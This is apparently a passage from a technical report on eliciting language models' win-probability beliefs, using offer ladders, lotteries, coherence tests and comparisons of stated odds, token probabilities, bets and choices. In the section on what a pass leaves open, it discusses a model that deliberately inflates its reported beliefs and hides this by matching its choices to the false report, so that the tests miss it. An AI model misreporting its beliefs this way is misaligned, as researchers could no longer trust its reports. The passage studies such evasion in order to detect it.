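The ratio gives the wrong belief if the taste for fighting grows with the prize, and it does not detect square-root caution. The second and fourth models in the table switch at the same offers at both prizes, even though their beliefs differ by 17 points.

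### Lotteries with known chances

To separate caution from belief, the researcher can replace the contest with a lottery at the same stakes. The model either takes the offer of 52.5 or pays 10 for a stated chance $q$ of winning 100. The researcher varies $q$ in fresh contexts and finds the value $q^*$ at which the model is indifferent. If $u$ is the value that the model places on its final amount of money, and it starts with 10 as before, then

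$$q^* u(100) + (1-q^*)\,u(0) = u(62.5) = p\,u(100) + (1-p)\,u(0).$$

The first equality comes from the lottery and the second from the contest, and together they give $q^* = p$ for any $u$. A risk-neutral model would switch at a known chance of 0.625 and the square-root model at 0.79, so the lottery lets us distinguish the two models, which the larger prize did not. This works like matching probabilities, except that the model compares the contest and the lottery each with a sure amount instead of with each other.

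An ordinary lottery leaves out any preference for or against fighting that the model acquired in training. The model with a belief of 0.50 and a preference for fighting would switch at 0.625 in the lottery, because buying a ticket doesn't involve fighting. One solution is to present the lottery as a contest in which the model still has to attack a rival, but a random draw with a stated chance decides who wins. A preference for fighting or settling then affects both sides of the comparison equally.

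The researcher should measure the attitude to risk in the same model that will face the contest, and in the same mode, with or without reasoning. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, but the strength of their aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent, and another has 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent. By their estimates, Qwen3 8B would usually choose the first and Ministral 3 8B the second. These models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral when it reasoned first. A new version of a model also needs a new measurement, because training can change the attitude. Buchanan and Foster brought the risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B close to chosen targets by training it further.

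Known-chance lotteries can't remove the effect of ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Tak and colleagues report near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason. A model that puts its chance of winning at 0.70 might therefore treat the contest like a lottery with a 0.60 chance, because the contest's odds are unstated. The procedure would then return 0.60, which is useful for predicting whether the model fights but understates its belief. The description of the contest can have a similar effect. When Tak and colleagues used a prompt to put a model in a mildly fearful state, it never chose to gamble. A frightening account of a war could therefore lower the switching point without changing the belief.

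Beliefs inferred from choices can also be imprecise in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision-makers with known beliefs and utilities and then tried to recover both from their choices. The choices gave a good estimate of how closely each decision-maker followed expected utility, but they barely separated its beliefs from its utilities, because expected utility multiplies the two. Adding lotteries with known chances makes the utilities recoverable in principle if the lotteries are varied enough. But for the same total number of choices, adding them narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1 percent.

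Helzner's model had to estimate how beliefs depend on several features of each option. A ladder estimates only one probability, and its lotteries use the same payoffs as the contest, so it should do better. But adding a few arbitrary lotteries to a set of contest choices probably won't be enough. The lottery ladder needs about as many calls as the contest ladder.

### Testing a reported belief without knowing the utility

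Another approach is to test whether the probability that the model reports could be the belief behind its decisions. Yamin and colleagues developed a way to do this without assuming any particular utility function. For each case, the researcher needs the reported probability $p$, the action $a$ from a separate conversation, and the true outcome $\theta$, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The test compares the model with a "near-rational" agent. In the choice between fighting and conceding, such an agent picks a probability $f$ of fighting that maximises

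$$f \cdot \Delta(p) - C(f),$$

where $\Delta(p)$ is the advantage of fighting over conceding in expected utility, and $C$ is a convex penalty, which means that its slope rises with $f$. Without the penalty, the agent would always choose the better option. With it, the agent can choose the worse option some of the time, as real models do. One choice of $C$, based on entropy, gives the logistic curve of the offer ladder. Others describe an agent whose preferences vary at random, or one that is reluctant to depart from a default way of behaving.

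The utilities can take any values, as long as they depend only on the action and the outcome. If they could also depend on the description of the case, they could explain any behaviour. For instance, if a model always fights rivals that have red flags, we could explain this by assigning it a high utility for fighting them.

**The report should be sufficient.** Once the researcher knows the reported probability, the action should give no further information about the outcome:

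$$P(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = P(\theta = 1 \mid p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Suppose the model reports a win probability of 0.60 for each of 200 contests, then chooses to fight 100 of them and concede the other 100. The researcher has all 200 played, including the conceded ones. If the model wins 60 in each group, its report passes. If it wins 75 of the contests it chose to fight and 45 of those it chose to concede, the report fails, even though 120 wins out of 200 matches the reported 0.60. The model must have used information in choosing that it left out of its report. The report would still pass if the model won only 30 in each group, because the condition tests for missing information rather than accuracy.

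A near-rational agent always meets this condition, because the case affects its chance of fighting only through its belief, and any remaining randomness in its choice is unrelated to who wins. A general taste for fighting or aversion to risk can't explain a failure to meet the condition, because it changes how often the agent fights at a given belief but doesn't help the agent pick out the contests it will win.

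**Choices should move steadily with the report.** If the model reports a higher chance of winning, it should fight at least as often. To see why, take two beliefs $p < p'$ and the agent's best fighting probabilities $f$ and $f'$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own belief:

$$f\Delta(p) - C(f) \ge f'\Delta(p) - C(f'),$$
$$f'\Delta(p') - C(f') \ge f\Delta(p') - C(f).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves

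$$(f' - f)\,\bigl(\Delta(p') - \Delta(p)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Fighting becomes more attractive as the chance of winning rises, so the second factor is positive and $f'$ cannot be smaller than $f$. With more than two actions, the condition applies to a weighted sum:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a, \qquad d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0),$$

where $q_a(p)$ is the probability of action $a$ at belief $p$, and $d_a$ is how much more that action is worth after a win than after a loss. An intermediate action can become more common and then less common as $p$ rises, as long as the choices as a whole move towards the actions that pay off after a win.

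The two derivations show that both conditions are necessary. The conditions are also sufficient, because when both hold, a researcher can construct an agent that produces the same data. At each observed frequency of fighting, the researcher sets the slope of the penalty $C$ equal to the advantage of fighting at the belief where that frequency occurs. The frequency rises with the belief, so the slope rises with the frequency. The penalty is therefore convex, and each observed frequency is the agent's best choice. The sufficiency condition means that the model's actions add no information about the outcome once the report is known, so an agent that draws its actions from these frequencies produces the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes.

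Neither sufficiency nor monotonicity is enough alone. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses at random and reports a random number. Its report is sufficient because its actions carry no information. The monotonicity condition is meant to catch such cases, but a rate of fighting that stays flat as the report rises passes its weak form, so a researcher should look for a strict rise. A model can also meet the monotonicity condition but fail sufficiency because it rounds its report too coarsely. It might report 0.60 both for contests where its chance of winning is 0.56 and for contests where it is 0.64, but fight more often in the second group.

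### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests in the same experiment that compared prompts with and without a scoring rule. They used four models and four diagnostic tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants), for 16 combinations. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. These medical decisions are only indirect evidence about contests.

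The reports failed the sufficiency test in all 16 combinations. To measure how much information the reports were missing, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much knowing the action reduced the squared prediction error.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Range over the four tasks |
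|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% |

The missing information was small on average for the stronger models, and the reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. But results differed greatly between tasks. On heart disease, the action helped noticeably for every model.

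Random variation in the reports may explain some of the failures. A single report is a noisy measure of whatever guides the decision, so the action can provide information that the report is missing. Averaging many reports for each case before running the test would show how much of the problem remains.

The sufficiency test still failed in all 16 combinations after the researchers recalibrated the reports to match the observed frequencies, using a method that never reverses the reports' order. In most combinations, the action carried more extra information than before. This is expected, because such an adjustment can merge different reports and cannot restore a distinction that the model never reported. Similarly, subtracting 23 points from a debater's stated odds might improve their calibration, but it could not add information about what the debater acts on.

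To test monotonicity, the researchers sorted the reports into five groups, from lowest to highest, and looked for utilities under which the choices moved in the right direction at every step. They found a strict rise in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data fitted the weak condition but did not establish a strict rise. Llama's choices on fever slightly violated the condition. None of the four models showed a clear strict rise on diabetes.

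Because the test searches over all utilities, a model would also pass if it steadily fought less as its reported chance of winning rose. An agent that prefers to lose could reasonably behave this way. When the prize is known, the researcher can rule this out by also requiring that the model fight more often as its reported chance rises.

A model's reported probabilities can also contradict one another even if they fit its decisions. If a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the model gives itself a 0.30 chance against a strong rival and 0.80 against a weak one, it should report an overall chance of 0.55. Yamin and colleagues ran a similar check using patients' characteristics instead of a rival's strength. The language models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily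 do well on this check.

### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes both tests behaves, on the cases tested, like some near-rational agent that holds the reported belief. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds that belief, and Yamin and colleagues say the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

A model could pass these tests while misreporting its beliefs in a very simple way. Suppose it acts on accurate beliefs but always adds 23 percentage points when asked, so that it reports 0.73 when it acts on 0.50. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the action adds no information about the outcome beyond what the report gives. The model also fights more often as its report rises, so both conditions hold, and some utility function makes the inflated reports look like the basis of its choices. The tests can therefore show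 that a report omits information the model acts on, but not that it is uniformly too high.

The offer ladder can reveal this kind of inflation because the stakes are known. A risk-neutral model with no taste for fighting or settling would report 0.73 but switch at an offer of 40, which implies a belief of 0.50. The lotteries and the larger prize help check whether a preference explains the gap instead. These methods all assume that the model chooses in the test as it would in a real contest. A model could hide its belief by making its choices match its false report, and neither the ladder nor the two tests would detect this.

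## How closely the measures agree

In the running example, the model's chance of winning is 0.73 by its stated odds, 0.60 by its token probabilities, 0.62 by its bets and 0.625 by its choices. The highest and lowest estimates are only 13 percentage points apart, but the decision threshold of 0.65 lies between them. The stated odds therefore predict that the model will fight, while the other three measures predict that it will take the offer of 55.

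Two measures can rank contests in the same order but still give different probabilities. Suppose the stated odds are always 13 percentage points above the token probabilities. Both measures then rank the contests identically, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Yet they give opposite predictions whenever the threshold for predicting a win falls between them. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that a researcher can substitute one measure for the other.

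The evidence on how closely the measures agree comes from factual questions, share prices, forecasts and decisions about other people. The model isn't judging its own chance of beating an opponent in any of these cases.

### Allowing for noise

A fair comparison uses a fresh context for each measurement, so that the model can't match one answer to another. It also uses the same description of the contest each time, so that only the question changes.

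Answers from separate contexts vary at random, so a gap between two measures isn't necessarily a disagreement. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give a formula for the gap that randomness alone would produce. They asked a model five times for the probability of an event and averaged the answers. They then asked again in a fresh context that also described a decision and its payoffs. If the payoffs have no effect on the model's belief, the average absolute gap between the earlier average and the later answer is

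$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of single answers without payoffs, and $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of answers with them. Averaging five answers divides the variance by five. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute gap when the errors are normally distributed.

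If both spreads are 0.09, the noise floor is about 0.08, so an average gap of 0.10 is only slightly larger than noise alone would produce. The squares of independent sources of variation add, so the part of the gap not due to noise is $\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.08^2}$, or 0.06.

The researchers estimated the spreads by running the same prompts twice with different random seeds and measuring how far apart the two answers were. The formula is approximate because models tend to give round numbers. When the models answered without reasoning, the second answer matched the first about half the time.

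The same logic works for any pair of measures. Suppose the stated odds of 0.73 are the average of ten answers with a standard deviation of 0.09, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. The choice-implied belief of 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.007. The gap between the two estimates is more than three times what noise would typically produce, so the measures disagree. The gap of 0.005 between the bets and the choices is too small to distinguish from noise.

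Noise also lowers correlations. If half the variation in each of two measures is random, their correlation will be only about 0.5, even if the beliefs behind them are identical.

### The model or one line of its reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, its answer depends partly on which line of reasoning it happens to follow. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each of three subjects, without committing to a number. For each case, they sampled five lines of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. The line of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case. This figure is rough because the study covered only two models and 30 cases per subject.

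Repeating a question after the same reasoning can make a measurement look more precise than it is. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of their variance comes from the reasoning. The average of 25 answers from fresh contexts, each with its own reasoning, has a standard error of 0.02. If all 25 answers follow the same reasoning, the standard error is 0.07, because averaging can't reduce the error from the shared reasoning.

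To predict how often a model will fight in a certain kind of contest, a researcher should average over fresh contexts. To predict what one agent will do in the middle of a contest, it is better to copy the agent's conversation, including its reasoning, and ask the question in the copy. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, so some disagreement between separate contexts is normal, even if the model acts consistently within each one.

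### Whether one measure agrees with itself

It helps to check that each measure gives consistent answers on its own before comparing two of them. Suppose the model, asked in separate contexts about a contest without draws, puts its chance of winning at 0.73 and its chance of losing at 0.40. Someone who sold it a ticket on each outcome at those prices would collect 1.13 and pay out 1 whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

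Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, $p_i$ is the model's probability for it, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the profit is 0.13 on two tickets, or 0.065 per ticket. This is also how far the probabilities are from being consistent, since lowering each by 0.065, to 0.665 and 0.335, makes them add up to 1.

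Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's movement in share prices. For each case, they asked about 14 overlapping events, using a new session for every question. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

When the researchers examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely, averaging five answers to each question reduced its incoherence only a little. Most of the incoherence wasn't random, since 95 percent of the answers were identical every time. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated it. This is a good reason to use fresh contexts when comparing measures, because a model that sees related questions together can make its answers consistent.

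Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the incoherence, in some cases tenfold. One of the most disruptive was a note that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70 percent had an effect. The numbers in a contest's description, such as the prize of 100 and the cost of 10, might influence a model's stated odds in the same way.

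*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also looks for Dutch books, but records only whether one exists, because a bettor can increase any guaranteed profit without limit by raising the stakes. Besides opposite events, it tests different descriptions of the same event and pairs in which one event includes the other. In a contest, for example, "I will win" and "my opponent will lose" should get the same probability, and "I will win easily" should never get a higher probability than "I will win".

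Measures can also look coherent because they hardly vary. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a reasoning model from the Qwen family whose stated confidence and token probabilities were mostly near certainty. The model shouldn't be more confident about a two-step question than about its second step if answering the question requires answering that step. Its stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9 percent of questions, largely because it was close to 1 for nearly every answer.

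When the model answered the same question 16 times, it often gave several different answers, each with a stated confidence near 1. The stated confidence in these incompatible answers added up to about 6 on average, when it should have been 1. Two measures that both stay near certainty can agree on most questions and still be nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment, the AUROC for that separation was only 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.60 for token probability.

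### Stated odds and token probabilities

Comparisons from 2024 found only a weak relationship between stated and token confidence. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models factual questions and had them add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. The rank correlation between these labels and token confidence was between 0.13 and 0.38, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by token confidence and compared the group averages, the correlation rose to at least 0.75 in six of eight comparisons. The two measures therefore tended to rise together across groups but often disagreed on individual answers.

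The correlation is weak partly because the scale has only two words. Llama 2 labeled 19 percent of its answers "uncertain". Even if those had been exactly the answers with the lowest token confidence, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.68, because two labels can't reproduce a detailed ranking.

Kumar and colleagues used a scale with six levels, from "very certain" to "very uncertain". GPT-4's correlation averaged 0.42 over five sets of questions. GPT-3's was around zero, and those of two small open models ranged from −0.14 to 0.15. The measures seemed to agree better in stronger models, but all the models tested are now several generations old.

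Newer papers also found that stated confidence and token probability agree poorly. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between the two measures when Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 rated their own translations. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points higher than token probability for the same items. The difference in the running example is 13 points. Kumaran also concluded that the two measures are not interchangeable.

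The prompt used to read the token probabilities affects how closely stated and token confidence agree, and which looks better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from five open models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. They then kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question. Another was the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

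The average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers changed too:

| Measure | AUROC for correct answers |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the plain question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks like the better measure when the model is asked the plain question, but it usually looks worse with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed which measure was better, by more than the statistical uncertainty. Most of the effect came from changing the instruction, so two studies of the same model can produce conflicting results even if their calculations are correct.

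The effect may be smaller in contests. Kim and Kang measured the probability of freely worded answers, and a model's answer to a plain question can begin with many other words. Forcing a choice between "win" and "lose", then dividing the probability of "win" by the combined probability of both words, removes much of that variation. Still, the prompts for the token probability and the stated odds should use the same description and instructions, except for the requested format.

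### Bets against stated beliefs

A bet tests a belief differently, because it commits the model to one side. Pal and colleagues asked seven models about future events and had them bet on the same events. The researchers began with bets on a fair coin. A market priced heads at either 0.25 or 0.75, and the model had 100 dollars to bet. A model told to maximise its average winnings (linear utility) should stake everything on the underpriced side, while one told to maximise logarithmic utility should stake 33 dollars, according to the Kelly formula.

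The table shows how far each bet was from the best one, in dollars. A distance of 200 means the model bet everything on the wrong side, and an asterisk marks any bet on the wrong side.

| Model | Linear, price 0.25 | Linear, price 0.75 | Logarithmic, price 0.25 | Logarithmic, price 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
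| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200* | 50 | 24 | 94* |

All the models except Gemma bet on the correct side when the true probability was obvious. Some of the errors in bet size may come from a mistake in the prompt for logarithmic utility. One of its worked examples recommended a bet of 13.3 dollars where the Kelly formula gives 40.

The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The questions all opened after the models' training data ended, and the crowd's forecast served as the market price. To measure each model's token probability, the researchers had it answer only "T" or "F". For the stated probability, the model wrote an analysis first. The researchers then gave the model the price in a betting prompt, asked it to form its own estimate, and required it to bet.

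The models often bet against the beliefs they had reported. At most 79 percent of the bets fell on the side the belief implied, for any combination of model, type of belief and utility instruction. The GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. When instructed to use logarithmic utility, most models also placed bets that were further from the best bet than never betting would have been.

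The bets were far more consistent across the two utility instructions. Pal and colleagues compared the sides each model chose under each instruction and report a correlation of around 90 percent, so random betting can't explain the mismatch with the reported beliefs. Noise alone also can't explain why the GPT models' bets matched their reported beliefs less than half the time, because random choices would match about half the time.

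A systematic difference between the prompts might explain these disagreements. In the betting prompt's worked example, the believed probability was ten points above the market price and the recommended bet was "Yes". If a model tended to copy that example, it would bet the same way under both utility instructions, whatever probability it had reported earlier. Reversing the example for half the questions would test this.

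### Whether the market price should change the belief

One objection to the experiment is that the market price is itself information. A model that reports a win probability of 0.73 and is then shown a price of 0.50 might reasonably lower its estimate. Its bet should then reflect the new estimate, so a mismatch with the earlier report wouldn't be irrational.

Suppose the model moves part of the way to the price and gives its original belief $p$ a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Its new belief is

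$$p' = wp + (1-w)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - q = w(p-q).$$

The new belief is closer to the price but on the same side of it. At a weight of one half, a belief of 0.73 becomes 0.615, and the Kelly stake falls from 46 to 23. The objection can therefore explain bets that are smaller than the reported belief implies, but not bets on the opposite side. Under linear utility, it doesn't explain smaller bets either, because the best stake remains 100 as long as the new belief differs from the price.

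The price could still reverse a bet in two ways. First, the model may replace its own probability with the price. It then has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt requires it to choose one. Second, the model may treat the crowd's evidence as independent of its own. If it starts from even odds, its own evidence alone gives 0.70, and it takes the crowd's evidence alone to give 0.80, then combining the two gives about 0.90. It should then bet on "Yes" at a price of 0.80, although its original probability of 0.70 implied "No".

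Neither seems likely to explain most of the reversals. A crowd of at least 100 forecasters probably has most of the information the model has, so their evidence isn't independent. The prompt also described the market as inefficient. A better test would also show the price when asking for the belief, and count only the questions where the two are far apart. For contests, telling the model that prices are random, as advised, removes the problem.

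Pal and colleagues also checked whether better-calibrated models bet more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25 across the betting experiments. With only seven models, even a correlation of 0.7 could easily be due to chance, so these results don't rule out a link.

### One belief behind sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion using a different method. They asked whether one hidden number per case could account for all of the model's answers, instead of treating any single answer as its belief.

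Nine models were tested on 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

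Each case had 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve described the same four decision problems in three ways. For example, the model should act if it puts the probability above 20 percent when it reads any of these:

- an instruction to act if the probability is at least 20 percent;
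- an offer of a bet that gains 4 points if the event is true and loses 1 if it is false;
- a statement that missing a true case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

The statistical model gives each case a hidden belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the language model acts in response to prompt $j$ is

$$P(\text{act}_j \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z})}}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

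The condition on $\beta_j$ means that the language model must act more often as its belief rises. The numerical report sets the scale, because the report must equal $z$ on average. The fitted values then give the belief at which the model acts half the time. For instance, if $\alpha_j$ is 2.77 and $\beta_j$ is 2, that belief is 0.20.

The researchers inferred $z$ for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, they could predict the decisions from the probability reports and vice versa. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions of decisions remained accurate when they fitted the statistical model on two subjects and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

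For the best models, a single stated probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers together, achieving more than 90 percent of their improvement over guessing. For example, if the full set of answers ordered 90 percent of pairs correctly, the single stated probability would order at least 86 percent correctly. For the weaker models, the single stated probability lost more of the information, and there was also less to predict.

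Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. Suppose such a model accepts a bet only above 0.45, although the payoffs make it worthwhile above 0.33. A researcher who sees it decline would conclude that its belief is below 0.33, when it could be 0.44. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain this, but the wager would still understate the model's belief. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted.

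The thresholds can also reveal a model whose reports are always too high by the same amount, which the sufficiency test can't do. Such a model would appear to act only when its stated probability was well above the instructed threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence that it didn't inflate its reports this way.

The four matched problems covered only low thresholds (5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent), so they tested whether a model acts on a small or moderate chance. A contestant facing the 65 percent threshold also has to hold back when it puts its chance of winning between 50 and 65 percent, where it expects to win. None of the prompts asked the model about its own chance of winning, which is what the debaters were overconfident about.

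The prompts may also have made agreement easier than it would be in a contest. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and some stated the threshold. A capable model can then write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and act accordingly. In a contest, it has to work out the threshold from the prize, the cost and the offer, and might not do so unless asked.

### Beliefs that move with the payoffs

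Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues included higher thresholds, from 9 to 91 percent, but tested only small models, three from Gemma 4 and three from Qwen3.5. They used 200 cases from 20 subjects, including loan defaults, machine failures and student dropout, and presented each decision in eight framings. One framing is much like choosing between conceding and fighting, but without an opponent. A buyer offers a firm 100 for an asset, and the model can accept or hold out for a larger payment that arrives only if a certain event happens. If the larger payment is 120, holding out is worthwhile only if the event's probability is above 0.833.

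The models reported a probability along with each decision, so the researchers could distinguish two kinds of error. A model might report a different probability when shown the payoffs, or report the same probability and choose the wrong action.

Both errors were common. After allowing for the noise floor, introducing payoffs shifted the models' beliefs by 0.16 to 0.24 when they answered without reasoning, and by 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, between a quarter and half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability given in the same response. Reasoning reduced the share of contradictory decisions to 5 to 8 percent for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models, but it remained between 15 and 50 percent for the other three.

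The odds a small model states when the prompt omits the payoffs may differ from the belief behind its decision. In the running example, a shift of 0.10 could lower the model's win probability from 0.73 to 0.63 and change its decision from fighting to conceding. The researcher should therefore ask for the probability twice, once without the offer and once in a separate copy of the decision prompt. The difference between the two answers shows how far the payoffs moved the belief.

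The researchers then trained the models to keep the beliefs they had reported when no payoffs were given and to choose the action those beliefs implied. The training never used the true outcomes, so it was meant to make the models consistent rather than accurate. Models trained to answer without reasoning shifted their beliefs by only 0.02 to 0.12 beyond noise. After training to reason through the payoffs, the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models chose the wrong action in fewer than 2 percent of cases with familiar framings.

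The improvements carried over only partly to new problems. When training left out a whole class of framings, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted their own beliefs in 16 to 43 percent of decisions with those framings. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on them than before training. By contrast, new framings hardly affected the stability of beliefs, while unfamiliar subjects made the shifts two to three times as large. A model trained on loans and insurance might therefore still misapply the payoffs of a contest, or change its belief because the subject is new.

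The researchers also tested whether models notice missing payoffs. Before training, models answering without reasoning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Training raised this to at least 85 percent. If a contest's description omits the cost of fighting, a small model without this training may still choose whether to fight. Researchers can't infer the model's belief about its chance of winning from that choice, because they don't know what chance would justify fighting.

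Training can also target coherence directly. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalised a model whenever its probabilities allowed a Dutch book. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did.

### Why the results conflict

Model capability is the most obvious explanation for the different results of the two larger comparisons. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and found that they often bet against their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found close agreement mainly in newer and more capable models. They gave the models the same cases and prompts, and agreement rose with capability, which is good evidence that capability matters. The small models' contradictions also fit this pattern.

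Model strength can't be the whole explanation, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed every coin bet perfectly but did not reliably bet in line with its beliefs about real events. The two studies also had no models in common, so any difference in their results could come from the models, the prompts or the questions.

The newer study, by Smolin and Wilder, used conditions that would favour agreement, because the model reasoned before every answer. Pal and colleagues compared bets, which the model had room to reason about, with token probabilities from a one-letter answer, although the model gave its stated probabilities after an analysis. Their betting prompt also included a price, which the belief prompts did not.

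The tasks differed as well. A patient's profile gives the model a short, fixed set of facts, so the model is likely to reach similar conclusions each time it reasons about them. A question about a company's revenue in 2027 doesn't specify which facts matter, so the model's answers may vary more between contexts. Neither study compared its results with the noise floor, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from this variation.

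The studies also use different standards for agreement. Suppose a model always reports a probability 23 points higher than the belief on which it acts. If it reports 0.73 when the price is 0.60, it acts on 0.50, so Pal and colleagues would count its bet as contradicting its report. Smolin and Wilder's predictions would be unaffected, because the model still acts more often when it reports a higher probability. Only their separate estimates of its thresholds would show the exaggeration.

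A contest resembles the Metaculus questions because its outcome is still uncertain, and it resembles the patient cases because the researcher can put all the relevant facts in the prompt. The stated odds of a strong current model that reasons first will therefore probably rank contests in much the same order as its choices do. They are less certain to fall on the right side of a threshold as high as 0.65. The researcher can check this with an offer ladder on a few contests and, if the stated odds are consistently too high, adjust them before predicting the model's choices in the rest.

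## Which measure predicts whether a model attempts, commits or gives up

In the running example, only the stated odds predict that the model will fight. One contest isn't enough to tell which measure to trust, because a poor predictor is sometimes right by luck. A researcher would have to take every measure in each of many contests and record what the model then did.

The closest existing experiments compare only stated odds and token probabilities. In them, models withhold answers or turn down paid work.

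### Comparing predictors on the same decisions

The researcher should collect all the measures on the same contests, since some contests are easier to predict than others. The model should then decide in a fresh context that doesn't contain its stated odds. A model that has just written "73 percent" may fight because fighting follows naturally from that number, and the number would then predict the decision partly by causing it. A choice-implied belief always fits the choices it was calculated from, so the researcher has to calculate it from some choices and test it on others.

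One way to compare two measures is to calculate, for each, how much better it predicts the decision than the outcome:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outcome}}.$$

Suppose a model states odds of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 for four contests, then fights the first two and concedes the others. The researcher has the model play all four anyway, and it wins the ones it rated 0.90 and 0.60. Both contests it chose to fight have higher stated odds than the two it conceded, so the AUROC for the decision is 1. The win has higher stated odds than the loss in three of the four possible win-loss pairs, so the AUROC for the outcome is 0.75, which is 0.25 lower.

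A positive gap isn't necessarily a fault. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose true chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which fights whenever its chance is above a fixed threshold. Its AUROC for the decision is again 1. Among the contests it wins, a chance of $p$ has density $2p$, and $2p - p^2$ of its losses have a chance below $p$. Its AUROC for the outcome is therefore

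$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6}.$$

Even a perfect forecaster has a gap of about 0.17, because it can't foresee luck. Comparing the gaps of two measures on the same contests is more informative than comparing one gap with zero.

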